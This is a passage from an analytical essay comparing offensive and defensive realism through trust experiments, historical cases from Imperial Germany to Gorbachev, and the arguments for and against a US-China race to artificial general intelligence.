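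Yoder and Haynes had already rejected offensive realism as a theory of rational states because of Kydd's model. They conclude from the experiment that the theory may still partly describe how people behave. All the players were in the same situation, with nobody to enforce cooperation, but only some assumed the worst, so anarchy alone can't explain the difference. Yoder and Haynes look for the explanation in mental shortcuts, distrust of outsiders, fear of losses and national cultures. They cite the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who traced China's competitive behavior in the twentieth century to its strategic culture. They also see worst-case thinking in Donald Trump's first administration, which was highly confident that China was hostile while experts disagreed.

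If they are right, Mearsheimer may have predicted much state behavior correctly but for the wrong reason. His advice to states would not follow, because a government could try to correct a habit of assuming the worst.

A rational state has to deal with rivals as they are, and arming can be its best choice if enough of them arm out of irrational fear. But such fear did not always make arming the best choice here. Many people armed without good reason, yet restraint still earned more, and the 91 cents and 65 cents already take account of how fearful the other players were.

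### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes are more confident about the direction of their results than about the size. If students are less practised than officials, they should depart from a rational model more often. The students still responded to stakes and trust mostly as the model predicts, so officials probably would too. The low rates of cooperation are harder to generalize, because more experienced players might do better. Yoder and Haynes nevertheless say that optimists now bear the burden of showing that policymakers behave differently. One study of undergraduates seems too little to justify that. It is good evidence that people can fail to reassure each other even in favorable conditions, but it doesn't show how often governments would fail.

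Officials might also do worse. In a 2006 study that Yoder and Haynes discuss, Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz found that students and military officers differed significantly in their choices, how much information they gathered and how they responded to uncertainty. Yoder and Haynes think these differences matter less for their own experiment, because the earlier subjects read realistic scenarios while theirs played an abstract game with clear payoffs. Their players were majors in a highly ranked economics program and probably understood such payoffs better than most people.

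The main limitation of the small payments is that they can't reproduce the large losses that concern offensive realists. Each step down the payoff table costs 33 cents, so in the terms of the running example L is 1 and D is 0. The worst result in a round was to earn nothing. In the disputes offensive realists care about, L might be 99. Larger losses would presumably make people more cautious, but they would also raise the level of trust at which restraint is rational. The experiment therefore can't show whether leaders facing ruin are more fearful than they should be.

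The laboratory experiment kept the assumptions of Kydd's model that make reassurance easier than it is for governments, such as motives that never change. It also made reassurance harder in other ways, because players could not talk, inspect anything or build trust over more than one step. A government with twenty years of treaties has more chances both to succeed at reassurance and to be deceived than two students with one move.

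Other experiments address parts of this question. Yoder and Haynes cite work by Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw, who found that only some people are disposed to worst-case thinking. They also mention Kai Quek's laboratory study on reassuring a rival through public commitments. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2021) used a survey experiment to study negativity bias in how Americans interpret costly signals, meaning the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A strong negativity bias would make it easier for states to lose trust than to gain it.

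In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used historical cases to examine how leaders and intelligence services judged their adversaries' intentions. Her cases are the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view of it as the Cold War ended, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Yoder and Haynes count her later book among the evidence that real decision-makers often form their beliefs in ways far from the rational model. The leaders she studied had far more to lose than students in a laboratory, but historical cases can't be rerun with a different first step to see whether leaders would have read it correctly.

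## Reckless rivals and the historical record

Glaser's advice assumes that a government and its rival both read evidence well. In "Realists as Idealists," his 2011 review of Glaser's book, Mearsheimer asks what happens when other governments don't. He sets aside his doubts about signaling and the offense-defense balance and argues that even if the theory is right, a state would find it hard to use.

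### The two objections

The first objection is that Glaser tells states how to act without explaining how they would come to act that way. In a manuscript of the book, quoted in Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Glaser finds "strong grounds for believing that states often do not act rationally." The theory can therefore matter outside universities only if policymakers change how they think, and Glaser doesn't explain what would make them do so.

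Mearsheimer contrasts him with Jack Snyder, another defensive realist (not the Glenn Snyder who reviewed Mearsheimer's book). Jack Snyder argues that states behave foolishly when powerful interest groups divide up policy among themselves, and that democracies mostly avoid this, so if he is right, more states should show restraint as democracy spreads.

The second objection is that the first state to take Glaser's advice would still face rivals that are reckless some of the time, and a reckless government may start a war that a sensible one would know it could not win. The state's allies might also fail to come to its aid. Mearsheimer concludes that such a state should try to become the strongest power in the system, though without seeking hegemony, and should seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might turn reckless.

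He accepts Glaser's reading of history only for the sake of argument. In a footnote, he says he often sees calculation where defensive realists see recklessness. He can't argue both positions at once, because if most great powers calculate well, the first state to follow Glaser's advice has far fewer reckless rivals to fear.

### How well the objections hold up

The review appeared in a symposium in the journal Security Studies. *Some critical reflections on Charles Glaser and the neo-neo synthesis* (Ramos, 2013) lists Jervis and Fearon among the other contributors. In his contribution, Copeland (2011) questioned how general the theory is and how much it adds to the study of real cases. Glaser's reply, "Defending RTIP Without Offending Unnecessarily" (RTIP is his book's initials), came last in the issue. The theory itself and Mearsheimer's other work already provide much of an answer to Mearsheimer.

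The first objection is about influence, but advice can be sound even if nobody takes it. Mearsheimer had said something similar two years earlier, when he called normative theories valuable tools and cited the enormous influence of Adam Smith. He too needs policymakers to change their minds, since he argued in *The Great Delusion* (2018) that the United States had spent the years since the Cold War chasing liberal aims that realism advises against.

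The objection is more serious when Glaser's theory is used to forecast what states will do. In *International Relations Theory*, Kydd says the assumption that states are rational is clearly false as a description, though it may be close enough in some contexts. Ramos adds that Glaser doesn't explain why one state is greedy and another a security seeker. A government therefore can't use the theory to predict how many dangerous rivals it will face.

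The second objection is more serious. As Mearsheimer points out, Glaser wrote his prescriptions for a state facing a rational adversary. The running example has already allowed for a security seeker that arms out of fear, and the same step can cover one that arms out of folly. If q is the chance that a security-seeking rival actually returns restraint, a state should show restraint itself when

tq > (L − D)/(1 + L − D).

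If L, the loss from being exploited, is 9 and D, the loss from mutual competition, is 5, the right-hand side is 0.80. A government that is 95 percent sure its rival is a security seeker should then show restraint if one in ten security seekers is reckless. If one in five is reckless, tq falls to 0.76 and the government should arm.

Mearsheimer has found a real danger that Glaser's prescriptions leave out, but states can weigh it in the same way as any other doubt about a rival. It makes competition the better choice in more cases, but not in all. Mearsheimer himself concludes only that in a world of reckless states "it sometimes makes sense to act offensively," which Glaser has never denied. Mearsheimer also attributes recklessness mainly to domestic politics, so if states have to compete because their rivals are reckless, anarchy alone does not compel them.

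His remedy is doubtful too. He admits that a state arming against reckless rivals will probably alarm them and make them more aggressive, and it may also alarm sensible rivals. Suppose one rival in five is reckless and attacks an equal in 10 percent of crises, while sensible rivals never attack. The overall risk per crisis is 2 percent. If the state arms until it is much stronger than its rivals, the reckless rival might attack in only 4 percent of crises, but sensible rivals, now afraid for their own safety, might attack in 2 percent. The risk would then be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.4 percent, so a costly buildup would have made the state less safe. If sensible rivals attacked in only 1 percent of crises, the risk would fall to 1.6 percent and the buildup would have helped. The review does not establish which case is closer to the truth.

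### What "rational" means in How States Think

Mearsheimer defended his reading of history in *How States Think* (2023), written with Rosato. They call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and comes out of a genuine debate among the people responsible. They find that great powers meet this test most of the time. The decisions they count as rational include Germany's choice to go to war in 1914, its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. They conclude that Germany's naval strategy before the First World War and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fail the test.

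A decision can pass this test and still be bad. Leaders may debate honestly, rely on a credible theory that happens to be wrong, and ruin their country. Mearsheimer and Rosato count NATO's expansion after the Cold War as rational because it rested on credible liberal theories, although Mearsheimer has long thought it a grave mistake.

Glaser asks whether the state had a better option, given its aims and information. Suppose a general staff debates for months whether to attack in the east or the west without ever asking whether attacking is easier than defending. The staff could pass Mearsheimer and Rosato's test but still fail Glaser's. Mearsheimer and Rosato's evidence counts strongly against the view that aggressive leaders must have been mad. But it can't show that security seekers are right to compete, because under the two scholars' definition, a government that chose restraint after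 a proper debate would also be rational.

### Imperial Germany

Mearsheimer's best German case comes before 1914. Bismarck fought three wars between 1864 and 1870 and turned Prussia into a much stronger German state, and the other great powers failed to combine against him. Mearsheimer points out that Waltz admires Bismarck's restraint after 1870 but says nothing about the wars.

But Bismarck did stop expanding. Mearsheimer notes that the European great powers fought no wars with each other from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914, and he uses this against Waltz's claim that a system of several great powers is especially prone to war. These periods of peace are also hard for his own theory to explain, since Europe was as anarchic in 1875 as in 1865. He could plausibly answer that the opportunities had run out, but then changing conditions would explain when states expand, and Glaser would agree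 with that.

Offensive realism predicts that Germany, the strongest state on the continent before 1914, would try to dominate Europe once the odds looked acceptable. Glaser's theory implies that a security seeker in Germany's position should have relied on strong defences and avoided uniting its neighbours against it, unless it was falling behind so fast that waiting was worse.

Germany built a battle fleet that alarmed Britain, which settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, then invaded Belgium and France. Many German leaders believed that Russian rearmament would leave Germany hopelessly exposed within a few years. Military Strategy Magazine reports the view that fear of falling behind the Entente of France, Russia and Britain drove Germany's key decisions.

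Jack Snyder attributes the policy to a bargain inside Germany. Heavy industry wanted the fleet, landowners wanted tariffs on Russian grain, and the army wanted a plan for quick victory. Each group got what it wanted, but the combined policies made Germany three enemies. Stephen Van Evera, another defensive realist, emphasizes the military's role more. In Mearsheimer's summary, Van Evera argues that professional militaries protect their own organizations by spreading dangerous ideas, such as the belief that whoever attacks first will win.

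The domestic explanation seems stronger for the fleet, which Glaser judges a mistake and Mearsheimer and Rosato also class as nonrational. The decision of 1914 is harder to interpret, because if German leaders were right that their position was getting worse, Glaser's theory could also recommend war. Their fear alone therefore isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

The timing of Germany's attack slightly supports the view that it acted out of fear rather than opportunism. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. If Germany had been looking for its best chance at hegemony, it would probably have attacked then. Instead, it limited itself to a diplomatic quarrel over Morocco and attacked in 1914, when Russia was recovering. This doesn't prove that war was Germany's best option, though, if Jervis is right that strong defenses would have made it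 secure.

Historians also disagree about Germany's motives. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that its leaders deliberately sought expansion. If he was right, Germany was at least partly greedy, and its conduct is weaker evidence about what security seekers do.

### Imperial Japan

Offensive realism predicts that Japan would try to dominate East Asia while China was weak and the European empires were distracted. On Glaser's theory, a country as short of raw materials as Japan might expand for security but should stop when expansion risks war with a much stronger enemy.

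Japan kept expanding. It took Manchuria in 1931, began a full war with China in 1937, and moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, then cut it off. Japanese leaders debated through the autumn and saw two choices. They could give up most of what they had won in China, or they could seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight the United States before their reserves ran out. They knew the American economy was several times larger than theirs but hoped early victories would lead to a negotiated peace.

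Mearsheimer and Rosato make a good case that this was deliberate calculation, and Jack Snyder makes an equally good case that bargaining between the army and navy led Japan to that point. The army wanted to fight on the Asian mainland, the navy wanted to go south, and neither could overrule the other. From 1936 only serving officers could be war and navy ministers, so either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In July 1941 the government compromised by planning to advance south while also preparing for war with the Soviet Union in the north. That plan makes more sense as a deal between the two services than as the choice of a state weighing its enemies one at a time.

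The two explanations cover different decisions, so both can be right. By the autumn of 1941, Japan had only bad options, many of them of its own making. Even then, a state that put survival first probably would not have attacked. If Japan had withdrawn from China, it would have lost an empire and its government would probably have lost its authority, but nobody was about to invade the home islands. Japanese leaders feared that concessions would leave them at America's mercy later. That fear could justify the attack only if the later danger was worse than an immediate war, which many of them expected to lose if it lasted long.

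The Japanese case slightly favors Glaser, because each expansion meant to make Japan more self-sufficient left it needing more oil and facing more enemies. It would favor him more clearly if it were certain that Japan was mainly seeking security.

### Nazi Germany and preventive war

Hitler wanted land in the east for its own sake. In Glaser's terms, Nazi Germany was a greedy state, and offensive and defensive realism both predict that a greedy state with enough power will expand. Its conduct therefore provides almost no evidence about whether security-seeking states must compete.

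The domestic theories don't fit Hitler's Germany very well either. Jack Snyder's theory relies on bargaining among interest groups, but these had little influence over Hitler, and in 1938 several of his generals were more cautious than he was. Hitler's ideology seems a better explanation. Mearsheimer and Rosato can point to calculation in how he pursued his aims. Mearsheimer adds that Germany nearly defeated the Soviet Union in late 1941, and that victory would have made it Europe's hegemon.

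The more useful question is how other states should have dealt with Hitler. *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War* (2021) describes how the League of Nations sought global limits on arms in the 1920s, believing that an uncontrolled arms race had caused the First World War. The effort collapsed amid the Depression, Japan's conquest of Manchuria and Hitler's rise to power. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, many people concluded afterwards that the democracies had failed because they let the aggressors outgun them.

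Mearsheimer draws a stronger lesson, suggesting that Britain, France or the Soviet Union would have done better to launch a preventive war in 1936, even though occupying Germany would have been difficult and costly. With hindsight he is probably right. But a rational defensive realist could have reached the same conclusion, because by then there was a good deal of evidence about Hitler in particular. He had set out his ambitions in print, left the League, introduced conscription and sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland.

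Suppose a war now would do 20 units of harm and remove the danger, while a later war would do 100 and happen only if the rival is greedy. Attacking now is better if the chance of greed is above one in five. In 1936, a well-informed observer might have put the chance that Germany was greedy far higher than that. If the chance is one in twenty, waiting has an expected harm of only 5, and a preventive war is a terrible mistake. Mearsheimer extends his advice to cover any rising power that might one day foolishly seek hegemony, and applies the same reasoning to China. The German example can't support that extension, because the case for attacking Germany rested on specific evidence about its government.

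The 1930s do support his worry about allies. Britain long declined to prepare an army for war on the continent, a choice he and Rosato call nonrational, and Hitler's opponents did not unite against him until it was almost too late. A state that relies on others to balance should allow for such failures when it estimates L.

### Do domestic causes rescue realism or replace it?

Defensive realists attribute restraint to the international system and aggression to domestic politics, which can make their theory look impossible to disprove. *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (Legro and Moravcsik 1999) charges that defensive realists and others have rescued realism from contrary evidence by borrowing causes from rival theories.

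Legro and Moravcsik think a school of thought should be coherent and distinct from its competitors. Realists traditionally explained events by the distribution of material power, while liberals stressed what different societies want and other scholars stressed shared beliefs or international institutions. Legro and Moravcsik argue that by the 1990s many realists let these other causes outweigh power, leaving a "minimal realism" that keeps little more than anarchy and rationality, which most of its opponents accept too. They propose to reserve the name "realism" for theories built on conflict and material power.

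They have a point about the labels. Snyder's interest groups are a liberal cause by this classification, and militaries that spread false beliefs seem to belong to the study of ideas. Glaser gives a state's motives and its information about other states as much weight as power and, according to Ramos, accepts that it is "open to debate" whether his theory counts as realist.

Realists replied to Legro and Moravcsik in International Security in 2000, in an exchange subtitled "Or Was Anybody Ever a Realist?" Peter Feaver argued that realism is largely about what happens to states that ignore the pressures of the international system. A realist can then use domestic politics to explain why some states ignore those pressures, and still predict that those states will suffer for it. Others objected that Legro and Moravcsik had defined realism more narrowly than most realists had.

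Feaver's reply works well for Germany and Japan, which ignored the danger of uniting stronger enemies and were crushed, but less well for Bismarck, who expanded and was rewarded. In any case, renaming Glaser's theory would not change whether security seekers must compete. If domestic politics caused the German and Japanese bids for empire, that still counts against the claim that anarchy did.

The worry about evidence matters more than the one about names. A defensive realist who cites domestic politics only after a state has behaved aggressively has explained nothing. Snyder partly avoids this problem because he says in advance which political systems should overexpand, so a run of reckless democracies would count against him. Offensive realists also need to say in advance what would count against their theory. If they call every attack a bid for power and every peaceful decade a wait for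 a better opportunity, no historical evidence could.

### The nuclear arms race

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other after absorbing a first strike. Glaser's theory should fit this case best. Retaliation would have made conquest suicidal, so a state lost little security by falling somewhat behind in warheads, and each side should have settled for forces that could survive an attack. Mearsheimer's theory predicts that both would keep seeking superiority, because a state that achieved it would be safer than any other in history.

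The United States and the Soviet Union both kept looking for a nuclear advantage. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defenses, as Glaser would recommend, and an accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the two sides later added thousands. They also made their missiles accurate enough to threaten each other's silos, and the United States worked hard at tracking Soviet submarines.

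One explanation is that neither side fully trusted its ability to retaliate. Even a small doubt about the balance is enough to restore most of the security dilemma. Suppose that secure retaliation reduces L to 0.1. With D at 0, a state needs only 9 percent trust to show restraint. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a technical breakthrough will let the rival disarm it, with a loss of 99. The expected value of L rises to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 99, or about 5, and the trust the state needs rises to 83 percent.

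The political scientist Brendan Green defends a view of this kind in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He argues that American leaders did not see the nuclear stalemate as permanent, and that they used arms control partly to steer the race toward technologies in which the United States was ahead. In his 2021 review of the book, "Still Powerful, Nuclear Revolution Theory May Require Qualifications," Glaser concedes something to Green but keeps the theory's central claim.

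Doubt about being able to retaliate is a good reason to build quieter submarines and harder silos, but a weaker reason to threaten the other side's, because putting them at risk makes a nervous rival more likely to fire first. American planners also had another motive. They had promised to defend Western Europe and thought the promise more believable if they could limit the damage of a nuclear war. Matthew Kroenig argued more generally in 2018 that a state with nuclear superiority can run greater risks in a crisis because it would suffer less in a war. Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019) debated his book in a published roundtable.

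This case fits Mearsheimer's description of how states behave better than any of the others. The two rivals had about the most favorable conditions for restraint that military technology has ever provided, yet they competed for another twenty years. Competing may not have made them safer. Neither ever found a usable advantage, and Glaser counts the American move to multiple warheads among the mistakes. The case can't refute his advice to states, but it should make anyone cautious about predicting that governments will relax once they can retaliate.

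### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, did what offensive realists say great powers don't do. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988, he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. He pulled Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

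Kydd treats these concessions as costly signals in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. A Soviet Union bent on expansion would not have given up tanks and territory it could use to invade the West, so Western leaders had good reason to revise their view of Soviet intentions. Glaser's theory easily explains why Gorbachev could take the risk. His nuclear arsenal protected the Soviet Union however many divisions he withdrew.

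The other explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Its economy had stagnated, and it spent a far larger share of its output on the military than the United States did. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that this decline made retreat the natural course, and that even Gorbachev's hard-line opponents had no convincing alternative. An offensive realist can accept this explanation more easily than Kydd's, because a state that can no longer pay to compete has to scale back.

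Economic decline explains why the Soviet Union wanted to save money, but it doesn't explain as well how far Gorbachev went. The economy had been slowing since the 1970s, yet earlier leaders had kept up the arms race. But the Soviet leadership decided against invading Poland in 1981, well before Gorbachev took power, which suggests that the empire was becoming too expensive for any Soviet leader.

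The two explanations also affect each other, because a signal is less informative if poverty would have forced a greedy state to send it too. Suppose a Western government believes there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is a security seeker, and thinks nine in ten security seekers would make the cuts. If only one in ten greedy states would make them, the cuts raise its estimate to 79 percent. If six in ten would because they are nearly bankrupt, the estimate rises only to 39 percent.

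Western leaders seem to have reasoned roughly this way. Ronald Reagan said in Moscow in May 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another time. But in January 1989, weeks after Gorbachev announced his troop cuts, Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over. Such doubts faded after Eastern Europe broke away, which was far harder than the troop cuts to dismiss as a way to save money or buy time.

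The end of the Cold War is the best historical evidence that great powers can reassure each other, and it distinguishes between the theories better than the German or Japanese cases do. A government that always assumed the worst would have learned nothing from the events of 1989. But the signals that worked were enormous, and Gorbachev sent them when his country was weakening. Kydd's account therefore seems right about why Western beliefs changed, while Soviet decline probably explains much of why Gorbachev was willing to give up so much to change them.

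An offensive realist would add that the Soviet Union lost its allies, then broke up in 1991, and that NATO later expanded into the territory it had given up. The breakup came mostly from within, and no foreign army took advantage of it. NATO's expansion is a more reasonable complaint, and it illustrates Mearsheimer's point: a state that reassures its rivals can't control how they use the advantage ten years later.

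## What the claim that states must race for AI assumes

People who say that governments must race for AI usually have the United States and China in mind. Mearsheimer and Glaser, who have written about that rivalry for years, disagree about how hard the two countries need to compete.

### Mearsheimer and Glaser on China

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, an essay in The National Interest, Mearsheimer predicted that if China's economy kept growing briskly, the United States would face a potential peer competitor and great-power politics would return "in full force." He thinks both have now happened. In a January 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he describes China as not far behind the United States in military power and says almost everyone in the American foreign policy elite sees containing it as a "strategic imperative."

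He and the political scientist Joshua Byun have also written a forthcoming book that extends his case for preventing a second regional hegemon. In a talk that The Singju Post transcribed in May 2026, they argue that if there were two regional hegemons, each would want to be the first to cause trouble in the other's region.

An audience member asked why two such powers would not agree to leave each other's regions alone. There would be only two of them, they would expect to deal with each other for a long time, and each could monitor the other. Mearsheimer replied that great powers hardly ever cooperate and that the incentive for "getting the first blow in" is enormous. That is a good answer if the first blow does lasting damage, but if the victim can recover and retaliate, both sides soon have a reason to stop. The case for an AI race likewise depends on the first blow doing lasting damage,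 since it assumes that the loser never recovers.

Few other realists are as worried as Mearsheimer and Byun. Byun describes a 2024 workshop where 14 realists who specialize in American strategy considered how threatening a second regional hegemon would be. Everyone except him and Mearsheimer thought it would be moderately threatening at most. Mearsheimer's own advice is also milder than his forecast might suggest. He wants to contain China but make almost no effort to roll back the power it already has.

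In *Will China's Rise Lead to War?*, Glaser (2011) was more hopeful. He argued that a mild security dilemma leaves room for restraint, and that a state is safer when its adversary is safer too. His optimism depends on Washington not exaggerating the danger from China's growing power, a condition that China-US Focus (2011) included in its summary of the article.

In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?*, Glaser (2015) suggested that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept a long-term American military role in East Asia. One of his reasons, according to a Belfer Center policy brief, is that the commitment to Taiwan feeds Chinese concerns about American motives. The bargain could therefore raise trust on both sides. But the commitment is hard to end in small steps, so the United States would be risking a great deal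 at once. Glaser called the choice between this bargain and the alternatives "a close call," and Easley, Kim and Glaser (2016) debated it further in *Grand Bargain or Bad Idea?*. His latest book, as the MIT Security Studies Program (2025) describes it, keeps the same outlook.

In *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, an interview for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked Mearsheimer whether AI could change the tragedy of great power politics. He said it would not, because as long as states have no "night watchman" above them, "AI doesn't matter." He expects AI to influence how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, without stopping them from competing.

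In the 2026 talk he mentioned AI only in passing, as one of the technologies that a rich and populous China would turn into military power. According to China Daily (2024), another state-run outlet, he also said that American restrictions on semiconductors could hurt China in the short term but that its engineers would eventually overcome them.

On this view, AI is an ingredient of power, much like steel or oil, so the United States should always want more of it than China has. A race is different because it ends when somebody wins.

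Glaser's argument about China concerns territory, sea lanes and nuclear forces, so applying it to AI requires some inference. Under his theory, the right policy would depend on whether AI makes attack easier, whether states can tell its peaceful uses from its military ones, and what each government knows about the other's motives.

### Four premises and a prisoner's dilemma

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, spell out what an argument for racing has to assume before they criticize it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A state races to AGI if its main aim in developing AI is to get there before anyone else. It will then avoid rules that slow down its own developers and will try to slow down its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four premises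 behind this policy:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing already or is likely to start.

The second premise makes AI development a race that one country can win. Without it, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, AI would still be valuable, but countries would pursue it as they pursue economic growth, and "there is no GDP race." A country that fell behind could catch up later or join with others to resist the leader.

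They reject the policy even though they grant all four premises for part of their argument. They think that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone, and that cooperation and deterrence are better options. They also deny that the United States and China are already racing to AGI.

They illustrate the view they oppose with a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it differs from the order in the stag hunt that two security seekers play.

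| Outcome for the state | Security seeker in the stag hunt | Either state in the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 3 |
| It races alone | 1 | 4 |
| Both race | 0 | 2 |
| It shows restraint while the rival races | −1 | 0 |

The first two rows have changed places. A security seeker in the stag hunt likes mutual restraint best, but if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather race alone, as a greedy state would. Describing the race this way therefore assumes that both governments would exploit a restrained rival. Under that assumption, restraint is not worthwhile in a single play, however much the two governments trust each other.

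A security seeker could acquire these preferences if a lead in AI were valuable enough. Let v stand for the value of racing alone, which has been 1 so far. Restraint is then better when 2t − L(1 − t) is greater than vt − D(1 − t), where t is trust, L the loss from being exploited and D the cost of mutual competition. For L greater than D and v below 2, this gives

t > (L − D)/(2 − v + L − D).

When L is 9 and D is 5, a government needs trust of 0.80 if v is 1, about 0.89 if v is 1.5, and about 0.98 if v is 1.9. If v is 2 or more, no level of trust is enough.

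A decisive advantage might well push v above 2, since a state that could dominate its rivals forever would never need to fear them again. But as with any military lead, its worth to a security seeker depends on how likely the rival is to turn hostile. So the argument must include a claim about what the rival wants, or might come to want, as well as a claim about the technology.

### What advocates of a race have said

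The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The recommendation assumes that AGI is feasible and that the United States has a competitor in pursuing it. The comparison with the atomic bomb suggests that AGI would also be decisive.

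The comparison is less helpful on the fourth premise. Scientists urged the American government to build the bomb because they reasonably feared that Germany would get it first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the American project continued.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which contains all four premises. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he writes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage." He adds that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and that China can still compete.

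He also considers a treaty as an alternative, but thinks it would be unstable because a state could break it and reach superintelligence before the others could respond. He wants the United States to have a comfortable lead partly so that it can slow down and make its systems safe at the most dangerous stage.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) base their argument mainly on China. They say that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds and that China means to revise that order. In their view, China favors international controls on AI because it intends to cheat and because, being behind, it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Verification also seems nearly impossible to them, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.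 They would deny China and its partners chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent. They conclude that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to keep "escalation dominance," the ability to outdo a rival at every level of a conflict.

The second reason given for China's interest in controls is weak evidence of its motives. A state that is behind would want everyone to slow down whether it was a greedy state hoping to catch up or a security seeker fearing domination.

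Dodge and Hochberg also write that computing power, talent and electricity are not amenable to inspections or ceilings. This is in some tension with their own policy, which depends on controlling the supply of chips. The two can be partly reconciled, because a seller can refuse a sale without inspecting anything inside China, but they also describe chips and cloud services leaking through the existing controls. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these claims, which asserts that verification is hopeless but does not examine any particular method.

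American officials say less about their reasons. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." In a June episode of Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the administration wants to keep the American lead. According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

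These statements assert the fourth premise and sometimes hint at the second, but they don't explain what losing would involve. The claim that China is far behind also weakens the case for hurrying, because a country with a long lead risks less by slowing down than one whose rival is about to overtake it.

### Four kinds of claim

The arguments for racing draw on four claims that are easy to run together:

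- Anarchy requires a state to outpace any powerful rival, whoever it is. This is offensive realism.
- AI gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage. This is a claim about material conditions, and if it is true, Glaser's theory may recommend competition too.
- China in particular wants to expand. This is a claim about one state's motives, which Glaser's theory also takes into account.
- Dominance is worth having for its own sake. A state that acts on this claim is not a pure security seeker.

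| Argument | Anarchy alone | Decisive advantage | China's motives | Dominance for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's recommendation | Not stated | Suggested by the comparison with the bomb | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner's essay | No, the danger is authoritarian powers | Stated | Stated, as part of that danger | Possible, since he wants "preeminence" |
| Dodge and Hochberg's paper | Stated in part | A lasting military edge rather than total domination | The main argument | Possible, since they want power to shape the world order |
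| Officials' statements | Not stated | Hinted at | Rarely discussed | Possible, since keeping the lead is the stated aim |

Neither Aschenbrenner's argument nor Dodge and Hochberg's rests on anarchy alone. Suppose the United States' only rival in AI were a united, democratic Europe. An offensive realist would still want to outpace it, because its intentions could change. Aschenbrenner would presumably count it as part of the free world, and Dodge and Hochberg would probably see it as an ally whose industry the United States should promote.

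If AI gave its leader only a temporary advantage, Aschenbrenner's argument would lose most of its urgency. Dodge and Hochberg's argument could remain mostly intact, because they expect China to cheat on any agreement and want a military edge however long it lasts.

Dodge and Hochberg come closest to offensive realism when they write that states will undermine any international rules that really restrict their power. But they also say that the United States and its allies would mostly obey such rules while China would not. Anarchy can't explain this difference, because it would make the United States cheat too. The explanation lies in the states' governments, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves say.

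They also reverse Mearsheimer's view that capabilities are easier to judge than intentions, writing that "the adversaries' intentions are clear" but that nobody can inspect AI capabilities. Mearsheimer also rejects the moral side of the argument. He told Global Times that he doesn't regard either the Chinese or the Americans as the bad guys.

Glaser could accept most of the detailed arguments for an AI race if their factual claims were true, even though the talk of having no choice sounds like Mearsheimer. Whether these arguments succeed depends on the evidence about AI and China.

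The fourth premise, for example, is a factual claim about what China is doing, which can't be deduced from anarchy. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive goes further and dismisses the belief that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg think China would speed up.

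### What the four kinds leave out

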